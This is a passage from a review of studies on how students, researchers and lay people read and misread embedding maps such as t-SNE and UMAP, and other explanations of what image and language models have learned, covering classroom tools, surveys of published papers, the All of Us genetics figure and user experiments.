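The tasks didn't test whether the analysts could spot distortion. By the measure above, Tuesday differs from Wednesday as much as it differs from Monday. But the map separated Monday crimes from the rest and grouped the other six days together, probably because the two Mondays made Monday the most common day and a flat map can show only the largest patterns. An analyst could have given the expected answers and still believed that crimes from Tuesday to Sunday formed a natural group. Heulot and colleagues asked about misleading places on a map, which may be why their trained analysts did so much worse.

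### Words and animals in the classroom

Children already know everyday words well, which makes word embeddings a popular subject for lessons. *Word2Vec4Kids* (Wiatrek, Verma and Martin, 2025) reports on 38 pupils aged 11 to 14 at a Texas school that specialises in science and technology. Each pupil spent five to ten minutes using a program built on Word2Vec, a model that represents each word by the words that appear near it in texts. One screen shows emotions on a PCA map, and pupils can type in a new word and see where it appears.

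Groups of pupils soon predicted which area their next word would appear in. They noticed that neighbouring words were often synonyms or antonyms, which makes sense because opposites such as "happy" and "sad" occur in similar sentences. They also remarked that words without emotional meaning, such as their own names, landed in the middle.

Wiatrek and colleagues don't say how many predictions were wrong. Their map was also easier to read than most embedding maps because they had biased it with pairs of positive and negative emotions to strengthen the contrast. A pupil could therefore guess that "ecstatic" belonged on the happy side without thinking about its neighbours.

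After the session, 44.5% of the pupils answered all the questions about concepts correctly. They had not taken the test beforehand, and the questions also covered other parts of the program. In one of those parts, a game, pupils travelled from "woman" to "queen" by clicking through chains of similar words. The software found these words using all 200 numbers in each embedding, because searching by position on the flat map had given poor results. Success in the game therefore did not depend on reading distances on the map.

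*Zhorai* (Lin, Van Brummelen and colleagues, 2020) compared a scatterplot with a bar chart in a pilot study of five eight-year-olds. The children had to say which habitat a computer character would choose for a camel. Four answered correctly with the scatterplot and three with the bar chart. A difference of one child is very weak evidence, and most eight-year-olds know that camels live in deserts, so they could have answered without looking at either picture. A question about an animal that the program placed in the wrong habitat would have been a better test.

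Lin and colleagues chose the bar chart for their main study of 14 children aged 8 to 11 because it matched the program's calculations better. The program took its similarities from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, not from learned embeddings. The children also saw diagrams that linked each animal or habitat to words from the sentences the program had received. When asked to identify the four sentences that had produced such a diagram, they averaged 3.54 correct. Children of this age can evidently trace a picture back to its data when the picture contains the words, which is much easier than explaining an unlabeled point on a map.

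Bandyopadhyay, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Visualizations of Word Embeddings for K-12 Students*, describe a three-dimensional word map with named axes. Pairs such as "boy" and "girl" define a gender axis, and pairs such as "father" and "son" define an age axis. The third coordinate combines everything else:

$$r = 2(1 - W \cdot P)$$

Here $W$ is the word's embedding and $P$ is a direction that roughly means "person". When $W \cdot P$ is 0.9, $r$ is 0.2, and when it is 0.1, $r$ is 1.8. "Computer", "chair" and "apple" all have a high $r$ because none of them is a person, so they could land close together even though they have little else in common.

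The map can also mislead readers about words for people. When the software completes the analogy "girl is to princess as woman is to", its first answer is "prince", although "queen" looks much closer to the calculated point on the map. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues explain that "prince" may be closer in some of the dimensions that the third axis combines. In a lesson on distortion, pupils could choose the nearest word by eye, compare it with the software's list of the ten nearest words by the full 300 numbers, and then predict where the same thing might happen on another map.

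## Reviews and interviews on how trained users misread maps

Researchers who publish embedding maps have far more practice with them than pupils or museum visitors, so their mistakes give a rough idea of how much technical training helps. The evidence comes mostly from published papers and interviews, which show what researchers use maps for and why. Unlike Heulot and colleagues' study of analysts, this evidence doesn't directly test how well researchers read the maps.

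### What 136 papers used their maps for

Jeon and colleagues searched the main visualization journals and conferences for papers on visual analytics, which means analyzing data through interactive pictures. They kept 136 papers from 2008 onwards that used a projection. Of these, 75 used t-SNE, more than twice as many as used any other method, and 31 used UMAP.

Two coders recorded what each paper used its maps for and identified seven tasks. According to earlier benchmarks and user studies, t-SNE and UMAP suit the three tasks of finding neighbours, outliers or clusters. PCA and multidimensional scaling suit the other four, which are judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the separation of labelled classes, and the density of clusters. Using a method for a task from the wrong group counted as misuse.

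Most papers used a suitable method for the finding tasks, but far fewer did for the judging tasks, where many relied on t-SNE or UMAP. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse among the four common methods. Jeon and colleagues show the rates in a bar chart but give a number in the text only for PCA and multidimensional scaling, around 50%, so UMAP's rate must be about half or more.

This way of counting is strict because none of the four methods suits both groups of tasks. A paper that finds clusters and then compares the distances between them on a single map counts as at least partial misuse, whichever method it uses. The count is also coarse, because almost none of the papers reported their settings and the coders had to judge by the method alone. Someone who misuses a map, for example by comparing two gaps on a t-SNE map, may still reach the right conclusion. The rates therefore measure how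 often researchers relied on something the map doesn't reliably show, which is probably more often than they were misled.

The papers' reasons for choosing a method are more worrying, and 44% of the papers gave none. Some called t-SNE a "default option". Others chose t-SNE or UMAP for being faithful to the data, then used it for tasks where it isn't. Researchers often cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that the method preserves the data's overall arrangement. But Topos Institute quotes the same paper as saying that UMAP may not be the best choice when that arrangement is the main interest. One paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimization is non-convex, but non-convexity is why different runs can end in different arrangements.

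### Why researchers choose t-SNE and UMAP

To learn more about these choices, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly used projections. They ranged from an undergraduate to a professor and had one to seven years of experience. Six worked in visual analytics, and the others worked in fields such as chemistry and bioinformatics.

Many participants knew little about the methods used to make the maps. Four had not heard of any besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell these three apart. Five had trouble deciding which version of a map to use because the result changed so much with the settings.

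Participants often chose a dimensionality reduction method on others' advice. Colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP to five of them, one of whom said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three familiar methods.

Several participants thought t-SNE and UMAP were "immune to criticism" because everyone uses them. Three chose UMAP because they feared reviewers would object to anything else. That can be sensible for someone who needs to publish, even if they know another method would suit the task better. Teaching such authors more about projection won't change much unless reviewers learn it too.

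Eight participants had adjusted the settings by hand until the map was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Readers of the finished map can't tell whether the groups were as clear in the versions its maker rejected.

The interviews had too few participants to show how common any of this is. Even in a random sample, three out of 12 would be consistent with anything from about 5% to 57% of all users. This sample wasn't random, since the six participants from outside visual analytics came from one university's online community and from personal referrals.

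### Why the warnings have not worked

Jeon and colleagues then asked eight specialists in projection why misuse persists despite so many warnings. All eight agreed that misuse persists, which is unsurprising because the researchers had recruited people who had written papers on the problem and showed them examples of misuse before asking the question.

Five specialists attributed the problem to software, since t-SNE and UMAP have excellent implementations and people who want to try something else struggle to find one that runs. Jeon and colleagues reply that good software exists for many alternatives, but few people may know about it. Two specialists said that even survey papers are too difficult for newcomers. Two others suspected that people naturally prefer well-separated clusters, which fits the bias that Doh and colleagues found.

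Misuse followed a similar pattern in papers published after the best-known guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019). Free, well-illustrated advice was clearly not enough to prevent it, even in the field that produced much of that advice. The guides may still have had some effect, since nobody knows which authors had read them or how the papers would have looked without them.

### Biology, chemistry, business and physics

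Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, looked outside computer science and counted 21,249 papers published between 2013 and 2023 that cite at least one of 78 projection methods. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were cited most, though UMAP was among the top three only in biology and medicine. They then read 71 papers closely: 20 from biology, 20 from chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. Hyeon Jeon is an author of both reviews, so the judgments in them about what counts as misuse are not independent.

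| What the researchers interpreted | Papers (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Several clusters, compared with one another | 46 (65%) |
| Axes, quadrants or regions of the map | 34 (48%) |
| The relationship to another variable, shown by colour or symbol | 29 (41%) |
| A single cluster | 23 (32%) |
| A single point | 9 (13%) |
| Several points | 8 (11%) |
| Outliers | 5 (7%) |

The two most common readings are the ones that t-SNE and UMAP support poorly. But these figures are not error rates, because PCA was by far the most common method in the 71 papers, and its axes and distances have meaning. Cashman and colleagues say inappropriate uses are common but do not count them.

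They give examples of authors who compared the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances. Others labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" or added grid lines, and one paper used the four quadrants of a map to define four clusters. Published maps like these may be one reason some museum visitors with AI experience read meaning into the axes.

Several papers report statistical tests on the projected data, which can make groups look more certain than they are. The problem is worst when the groups come from the map. For example, a t-test comparing the lower and upper halves of 100 random numbers from a bell curve gives a value of about 13, when about 2 is enough for significance, even though the halves differ only because the numbers were sorted.

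Researchers most often used a map to confirm something they already knew. In one study, researchers measured honeys from different flowers with an "electronic tongue" and took the separate groups on a PCA map as evidence that the device could tell the honeys apart. Other researchers first checked that known groups separated, then searched the same map for new patterns. Checking known groups is a reasonable first step, but a map that gets them right can still misplace other items. Lay readers can seldom make this check unless they know the items, as SPECTRA's users knew their own recordings.

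### A map of human genetic data

In February 2024, *Nature* published a paper from All of Us, a US programme that aims to collect DNA from a million people. Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) describes one figure as a UMAP map of the participants' genetic data, with distinct clusters that appeared to line up with racial and ethnic groups. The legend listed race, ethnicity and ancestry together. Participants reported their own race and ethnicity, as the computational biologist Lior Pachter points out in a passage included in the blog post *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity* (2024).

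In the same week, Kozlov (2024) covered the criticism for *Nature*'s news section in *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, reporting that some geneticists feared the figure could reinforce racist beliefs. Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory said that many people would take such figures as support for the idea that race and genetics are closely aligned.

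Some lay readers took the figure at face value. The blog Jabberwocking quoted the news report's warning about "several distinct colourful blobs", but summarized the figure as having made genetically similar groups "visible even to laymen". *Genetics Study Spurs Cries of Racism* (2024), on the political site Hot Air, admitted that some of the science was too difficult and described the figure as a graph of the study's results so far. Topos Institute published its explanation of UMAP because the same figure was circulating as proof of "genetic racial groups".

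These posts show that the misreading happened, but not how many ordinary readers made it. Some of the people who spread the figure may have already held racist beliefs and been ready to use any picture that seemed to support them.

Among the critics, Birney called the distinctness of the groups an "artefact/feature of UMAP". In a passage quoted by Topos Institute, Pachter argued that UMAP distorts local structure as well as overall distances and has no guarantee of performance. UMAP ranks among the best methods for preserving neighbours in the benchmarks that Jeon and colleagues rely on. That ranking is compatible with Pachter's criticism, because even the best available flat map may get many neighbours wrong.

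A different method would not necessarily remove the clusters. *Getting genetic ancestry right* (2022) explains that PCA maps also show groups roughly matching the continents when the data come from people in a few dozen places worldwide. It is like sampling paint from three spots on a smooth colour gradient and finding three separate colours. This applies less directly to All of Us, whose participants live in the United States, but even an accurate map can mislead readers about the people missing from it.

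The clusters were also coloured by racial name, which added to the problem. According to Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry*, a later study of people in the US found that racial and ethnic categories don't accurately reflect genetic ancestry, and its researchers advised against using them as a substitute for ancestry.

### Teaching people or choosing the map for them

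One response is to teach authors and readers what a map can show. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who study glia (the supporting cells of the nervous system), says that the distances between cell types on a UMAP map are meaningless. For analysts in general, *Unveiling high dimensional backstage*, by Jeon, Lee and colleagues, reviews 133 papers on making projections more reliable.

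The main argument for teaching is that no method is best for everything, so authors may have to weigh accuracy against speed or compare several maps of the same data. People who understand the methods can also question other people's maps. The argument against teaching is that existing guides have not ended the misuse, and many authors have little reason to read them.

The alternative is to let software choose. Jeon and colleagues "cautiously but strongly" recommended this in an earlier version of their review, dated October 2025. They imagined a program called VoyagerDR that would take a dataset and a task and recommend the best method and settings. They argued that most of the necessary knowledge already exists in benchmarks and guidelines, and that it now has to be put into a form that software can use. They also admitted that people who rely on such a program may never learn to judge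 its results.

The 2026 version gives more weight to that risk. VoyagerDR is gone, and Jeon and colleagues now propose that software handle repetitive work such as tuning while people make the final decisions. The software could also warn users about unsuitable settings, with help adapted to how much each person knows. The researchers recommend workshops and tutorials as well, and a routine that authors can follow immediately:

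1. Decide what the map is for.
2. Choose a method and a quality measure that suit this task.
3. Adjust the settings by that measure.
4. Check where the finished map is distorted.

The third step would replace tuning by eye, which eight of the 12 interviewees had done. Cashman and colleagues also want simple guidelines and software that recommends a method, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the software should decide.

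The fourth step is still necessary when the method is well chosen. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) proved in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably* that t-SNE can hide real clusters as well as draw false ones. Software that follows the benchmarks and picks t-SNE for finding clusters could therefore still produce a false group.

Lay readers cannot choose or check the method, so automating that choice would help them only through the person who makes the map. The software would also fit the map to that person's task, which may differ from the readers' task. A designer who wants visitors to find groups of sounds would probably get t-SNE or UMAP, but visitors might then compare the gaps between the groups. For a public display, the software would have to account for what viewers are likely to do. It might then choose densMAP or UMATO, which Jeon and colleagues present as better at preserving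 distances.

Museums can teach the public little more than what fits in a few sentences beside the map. The researchers' record suggests that this will help only modestly, but the comparison is not entirely fair because some researchers had a professional reason to stick with a popular method. A museum visitor has no such reason to doubt a label that says "the gaps don't mean anything".

The Simply Statistics article favours a third remedy, leaving these maps out. It says authors should consider exactly what a plot shows and what insight readers should take from it. Leaving the map out makes most sense when readers can't examine the items. Readers of the genetics figure had only coloured dots, whereas museum visitors could play the sounds and notice that a siren was in an odd place.

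## Tests of other explanations of learned features on lay people

Besides embedding maps, other explanations of what a model has learned show what a single part of a network responds to, which examples a model compares with a new picture, or how much each variable counts in a prediction. Researchers have tested some of these on far more people than any embedding map. In several of the tests, people also had to predict what the model would do, which is better evidence of understanding than their feeling that they understood.

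### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

An image network contains thousands of units, each responding to some pattern in a picture. In a convolutional network, the average of a unit's activation grid (the older kind of "feature map") measures how strongly a photograph activates the unit. There are two common ways to show people what a unit responds to. One is to collect the photographs that activate it most. The other is feature visualisation, in which software adjusts the pixels of an artificial image step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

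*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural images with feature visualizations in a forced-choice task. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared in the middle. Participants chose the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, then saw the right answer. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For lay participants, the researchers described the strongly activating images as the "favorite images" of a "computer program".

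In the first experiment, ten experts chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs as examples and 82% with synthetic images. Without examples they were close to chance. The second experiment had 13 lay participants and 10 experts, who together reached 91% with natural photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = .44). With only 23 people, a difference of a few points could go unnoticed, but the task evidently doesn't require training.

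The number of examples mattered too. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and nothing to contrast it with, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. If the same holds for sounds, designers should show what a region of a map contains by playing several recordings from it, instead of covering it with a generated picture like Jonason and Sturm's mushrooms.

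Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test nine networks with more than 1,900 online workers. With natural photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the older network Borowski and colleagues had used.

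The 80% accuracy depends on easy test photographs, taken from the very ends of the unit's range. For two networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise the unit's most typical images, but were much worse at predicting how it responds to other images.

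The museum's map, which gave three sample sounds per cluster, had a similar weakness. A visitor who hears three clear dog barks learns what the middle of the cluster is like but may still not know why a squeaking gate lies at its edge. Including a few sounds from the edge would probably help.

### Right answers by elimination

The forced-choice task is also flawed because participants can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit. For example, someone who sees corn among the weakly activating images can rule out a new photograph of corn. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by keeping the weakly activating images but replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. Participants still did better than guessing, choosing correctly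 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

Zimmermann and colleagues had reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. These are about 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, so ViT-B/32 has the larger gain despite its lower score. Borowski and colleagues' scores are probably somewhat inflated too. Their condition without examples couldn't show this because it left out the weakly activating images as well as the strongly activating ones.

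Contrast cases are still worth showing. Three participants in the 2020 study said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, and a person who can rule out corn knows something about the unit. But a test with easy contrasts measures little; on a map of sounds, for example, anyone can tell that a siren doesn't belong in a cluster of birdsong. A sound from just outside the cluster, such as a squeaky toy, would be a better test and would probably teach people more, since it shows where the model's boundary for birdsong lies.

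*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a way to make the two options more alike. In its experiment, 174 online participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would activate a unit more. The participants found a vision transformer, a newer type of network, significantly harder to interpret than two older ones. A sound map could use the same method by playing visitors two altered versions of a bark, one without its echo and one without the background traffic, and asking which change moves its point further. To guess correctly, visitors would need some grasp of why the bark is where it is, which is the second level of understanding.

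### Pointing, describing and feeling sure

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understood features without giving them answers to choose from. The features had been extracted from six vision transformers by sparse autoencoders. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those photographs. In one experiment, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature would be active. In the other, they described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people, recruited online, who passed the practice and attention checks.

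Some features respond to a small spot and others to half the picture, so a lucky click is more likely for some than for others. The score for a click tries to allow for this:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the picture in which the feature is no more active than at the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ is the share in which it is no more active than its average. If $p_\mu$ is 0.7, a click with $p = 0.85$ scores 0.75, and a click with $p = 0.35$ scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but this is only approximate. Random clicks in this example would average 0.40, because the feature is below its average activation in most of the picture.

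| Model | Click score (× 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and ViT-S learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks trained without such labels, and all of them did worse than ViT-B, which is similar in size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet for those features their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least. The differences in confidence are small, so people may have felt about equally sure whether or not they had understood. Heulot and colleagues found the same when analysts judged misleading maps.

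Models tended to score higher when their features were active in small, well-defined areas and when their broad measure of similarity (a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass) matched people's judgments. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, made no clear difference. Six models are too few to confirm these patterns. If broad agreement also makes maps easier to read, designers could choose a feature extractor by checking which one best matches people's judgments of how similar very different sounds are, such as a dog, a violin and a drill.

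People can describe a feature correctly and still predict its activity poorly. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described two features of an image model and then predicted how active each would be on new images. Most correctly named the features as "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the true activations at an average of only .51 for branches and .63 for water, with wide differences between people. A language model given captions of the image parts instead of the images reached .66 and .88.

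Seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of the test images that did not activate the feature at all, and these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. A short description such as "water" doesn't specify whether a puddle or a wet road counts. One-word labels on a map have the same problem, so a slightly longer label, or one with an example that narrowly falls outside the category, may be worth the space.

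### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Some explanations justify a single decision. A heatmap marks the parts of a photograph that influenced the model's decision. A prototype explanation shows a patch of the photograph beside a patch from a training image that the model matches to it, much like showing an item's nearest neighbour on a map.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods of each kind on nearly 1,000 people, using tasks designed for people who know little about machine learning. Many of the photographs showed birds of similar species, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants would have to use the explanations. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task,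 they saw four predictions side by side, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The participants liked having explanations, even though the explanations helped them only a little to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

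For prototype explanations, participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings differed from the model's similarity scores. The museum visitors had the same trouble with the siren among the musical instruments. Clearer pictures won't fix this, because the model computes similarity differently from how people judge it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people to put fine-grained numbers on vague ideas and hides the activation values that the model relies on. The first objection applies to the similarity ratings but barely to the 40%, which comes from a choice among four options. Kim and colleagues had reasons for hiding information. One of the models uses a decision tree of 511 nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants saw most of the path already filled in and made only the last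 two decisions. Lay people might well have done worse without this simplification.

### When variety looks like a mistake

Concept-based explanations show a set of similar image snippets to convey what a model has recognised in a picture. The snippets never match exactly, and the differences can be a good sign. For example, if a model classifies a scene as dangerous because people are on the railway tracks, its snippets might show people walking, sitting or playing on tracks. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether people appreciate such differences.

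Thirty-three participants, aged 20 to 68, judged a simulated AI that classified 60 railway scenes as dangerous or not. Müller had chosen all the snippets by hand. Some sets of snippets closely matched the scene. In other sets, the people shown were in the same position relative to the tracks but did various things, or all did the same wrong thing, or did the right thing in various positions.

Müller expected people to rate sets with varied actions as highly as exact matches, since what someone is doing matters less than where they are. Participants rated the varied sets lower, about the same as sets in which every action was wrong. They did notice when the snippets got the relation to the tracks wrong, and rated the AI lower. Participants were free to decide what their ratings should reflect, so those who gave low ratings may have seen the common theme and still preferred a closer match.

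A cluster on a map is also a set of varied items. A door slam, a dropped book and a drum hit might be in one cluster because all three start suddenly, but some visitors who hear them may conclude that the computer is confused. Müller's result suggests that many people would need a hint about what to listen for, even with a button that plays the sounds in a row.

### Satisfied users of a no-code tool

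In *HIVE*, people's preferences did not match their performance. Many newer studies record only preferences. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in DashAI, a program for training models on tables of data without programming. Ten novices and ten experts used three kinds of explanation. One plots how the prediction changes with a single variable, one ranks the variables by how much the model's performance drops when their values are shuffled, and one divides a single prediction into contributions from each variable.

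Between 80% and 100% of participants succeeded at each task. But tasks that involved an explanation counted as successful if the explanation appeared on the screen and the participant interpreted it aloud. Abarca and colleagues don't mention checking whether the interpretation was correct. Only half the participants did the three explanations one by one, so the lowest figure, 80%, probably means eight out of ten people.

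The participants were very satisfied. On a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 both for usefulness and for the statement that the explanations "show me how accurate it is". The second rating is worrying because none of the three explanations shows a model's accuracy. The shuffling method comes closest, but it gives only the drop in performance, without the starting level. The participants had looked at the model's results in an earlier step and may have been thinking of those.

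Novices were more positive than experts, though the difference was not significant (p = .082). Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the model, but nobody used the program without explanations, so the ratings can't show an improvement. Like the museum visitors' self-ratings, they also can't replace a test of understanding.

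### Hovering, filtering and editing

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations of an image classifier work better when people can interact with them. Each of their 24 participants tried 12 mock-up explanations of how a model identifies birds. Half the participants knew little about machine learning, but all had some connection to a university or research institution.

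The mock-ups combined three types of explanation (heatmaps, concepts and prototypes) with four ways of presenting them. One was static, one had a slider that hid the less important parts, one named or located a part of the bird when the cursor moved over it, and one let people edit the bird and watch the explanation change.

People preferred the hover version to the static and editable ones, and found it the easiest for connecting the explanation to the photograph. It also gave them labels or locations that the static version lacked, so the extra information may have mattered as much as the interaction. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly across the four presentations. Participants also had to name the most and least important parts of each bird, which could have tested their understanding, but Panigrahi and colleagues don't report how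 many answers were right.

The editable version is the most relevant to maps, because FXplorer and Praxis offer something like it. Each bird had six parts with two options each, giving 64 possible birds, which twelve participants found overwhelming. In 61 of the 72 trials, people made one change at a time and undid it before trying another. Sixteen had been confused by the static concept explanations, and six participants used the edits to reach a more accurate reading. Some people can apparently work out what a display means by changing its input, provided the effects of different changes don't mix. On a sound map, the interface could keep effects separate by letting visitors add echo or raise the pitch, but not both at once.

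### Maps of features inside language models

In 2024 Anthropic published an interactive map of what its language model Claude 3 Sonnet had learned. Its researchers had used sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which become active for a recognisable subject. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its nearest neighbours include features for Alcatraz and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone look up features of openly available models. For each feature, it typically shows a short label, often written by a language model, and passages in which the feature is most active.

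A map of this kind is a "feature map" in a third sense. Each point represents a part of the model and doesn't correspond to a recording or photograph. A feature is a direction described by a list of numbers, so UMAP can project it like any other such list. But readers also need to learn, first, what a feature is, and then that points close together represent features with similar directions inside the model. Two features that are often active in the same texts may still be far apart on the map.

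Text examples also take longer to compare, since a person can take in nine photographs at a glance but needs a minute or more to read nine passages. Most readers will probably rely on the label, and therefore on the skill of the language model that wrote it.

Researchers usually score such labels with language models, according to Chiaburu and colleagues. One model writes a label from some examples, then the same model or another one uses it to predict how active the feature will be elsewhere. A high score shows that a language model can use the label, but not that a lay reader can. The experiments with human participants by Borowski, Zimmermann, Colin and Chiaburu and their colleagues all concerned image models. A suitable test would show people a label and two new passages, one that activates the feature and one that activates its neighbour on the map. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature,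 the second passage might be about Alcatraz.

### Prediction tasks for a map

Other recent studies of image models contain tasks that would suit maps. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 users looked for the intruder among five images that otherwise shared a concept. The same task, with four sounds from one cluster and one from the cluster next to it, would show whether visitors can hear what the model has grouped. It is worth asking people why they chose an item, because they may pick the right one for an unintended reason. In the paper's example, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat.

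*ConEx* (2026) lets its 58 participants choose up to three of five answers, or none, which reveals uncertainty that a forced choice hides. On a map, visitors could show their uncertainty by drawing a circle of any size around where they expect a new sound to appear.

*VisionLogic* (2025) comes closest to testing what a museum would want to know. Online participants studied explanations of a model's decisions in three rounds of 5, 10 and 15 images, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without explanations. Museum visitors could similarly study the map, then guess without it which familiar sounds the computer would place each new sound next to. A comparison group could spend the same time with the sounds in a plain list, to show how much people can guess by ear alone.
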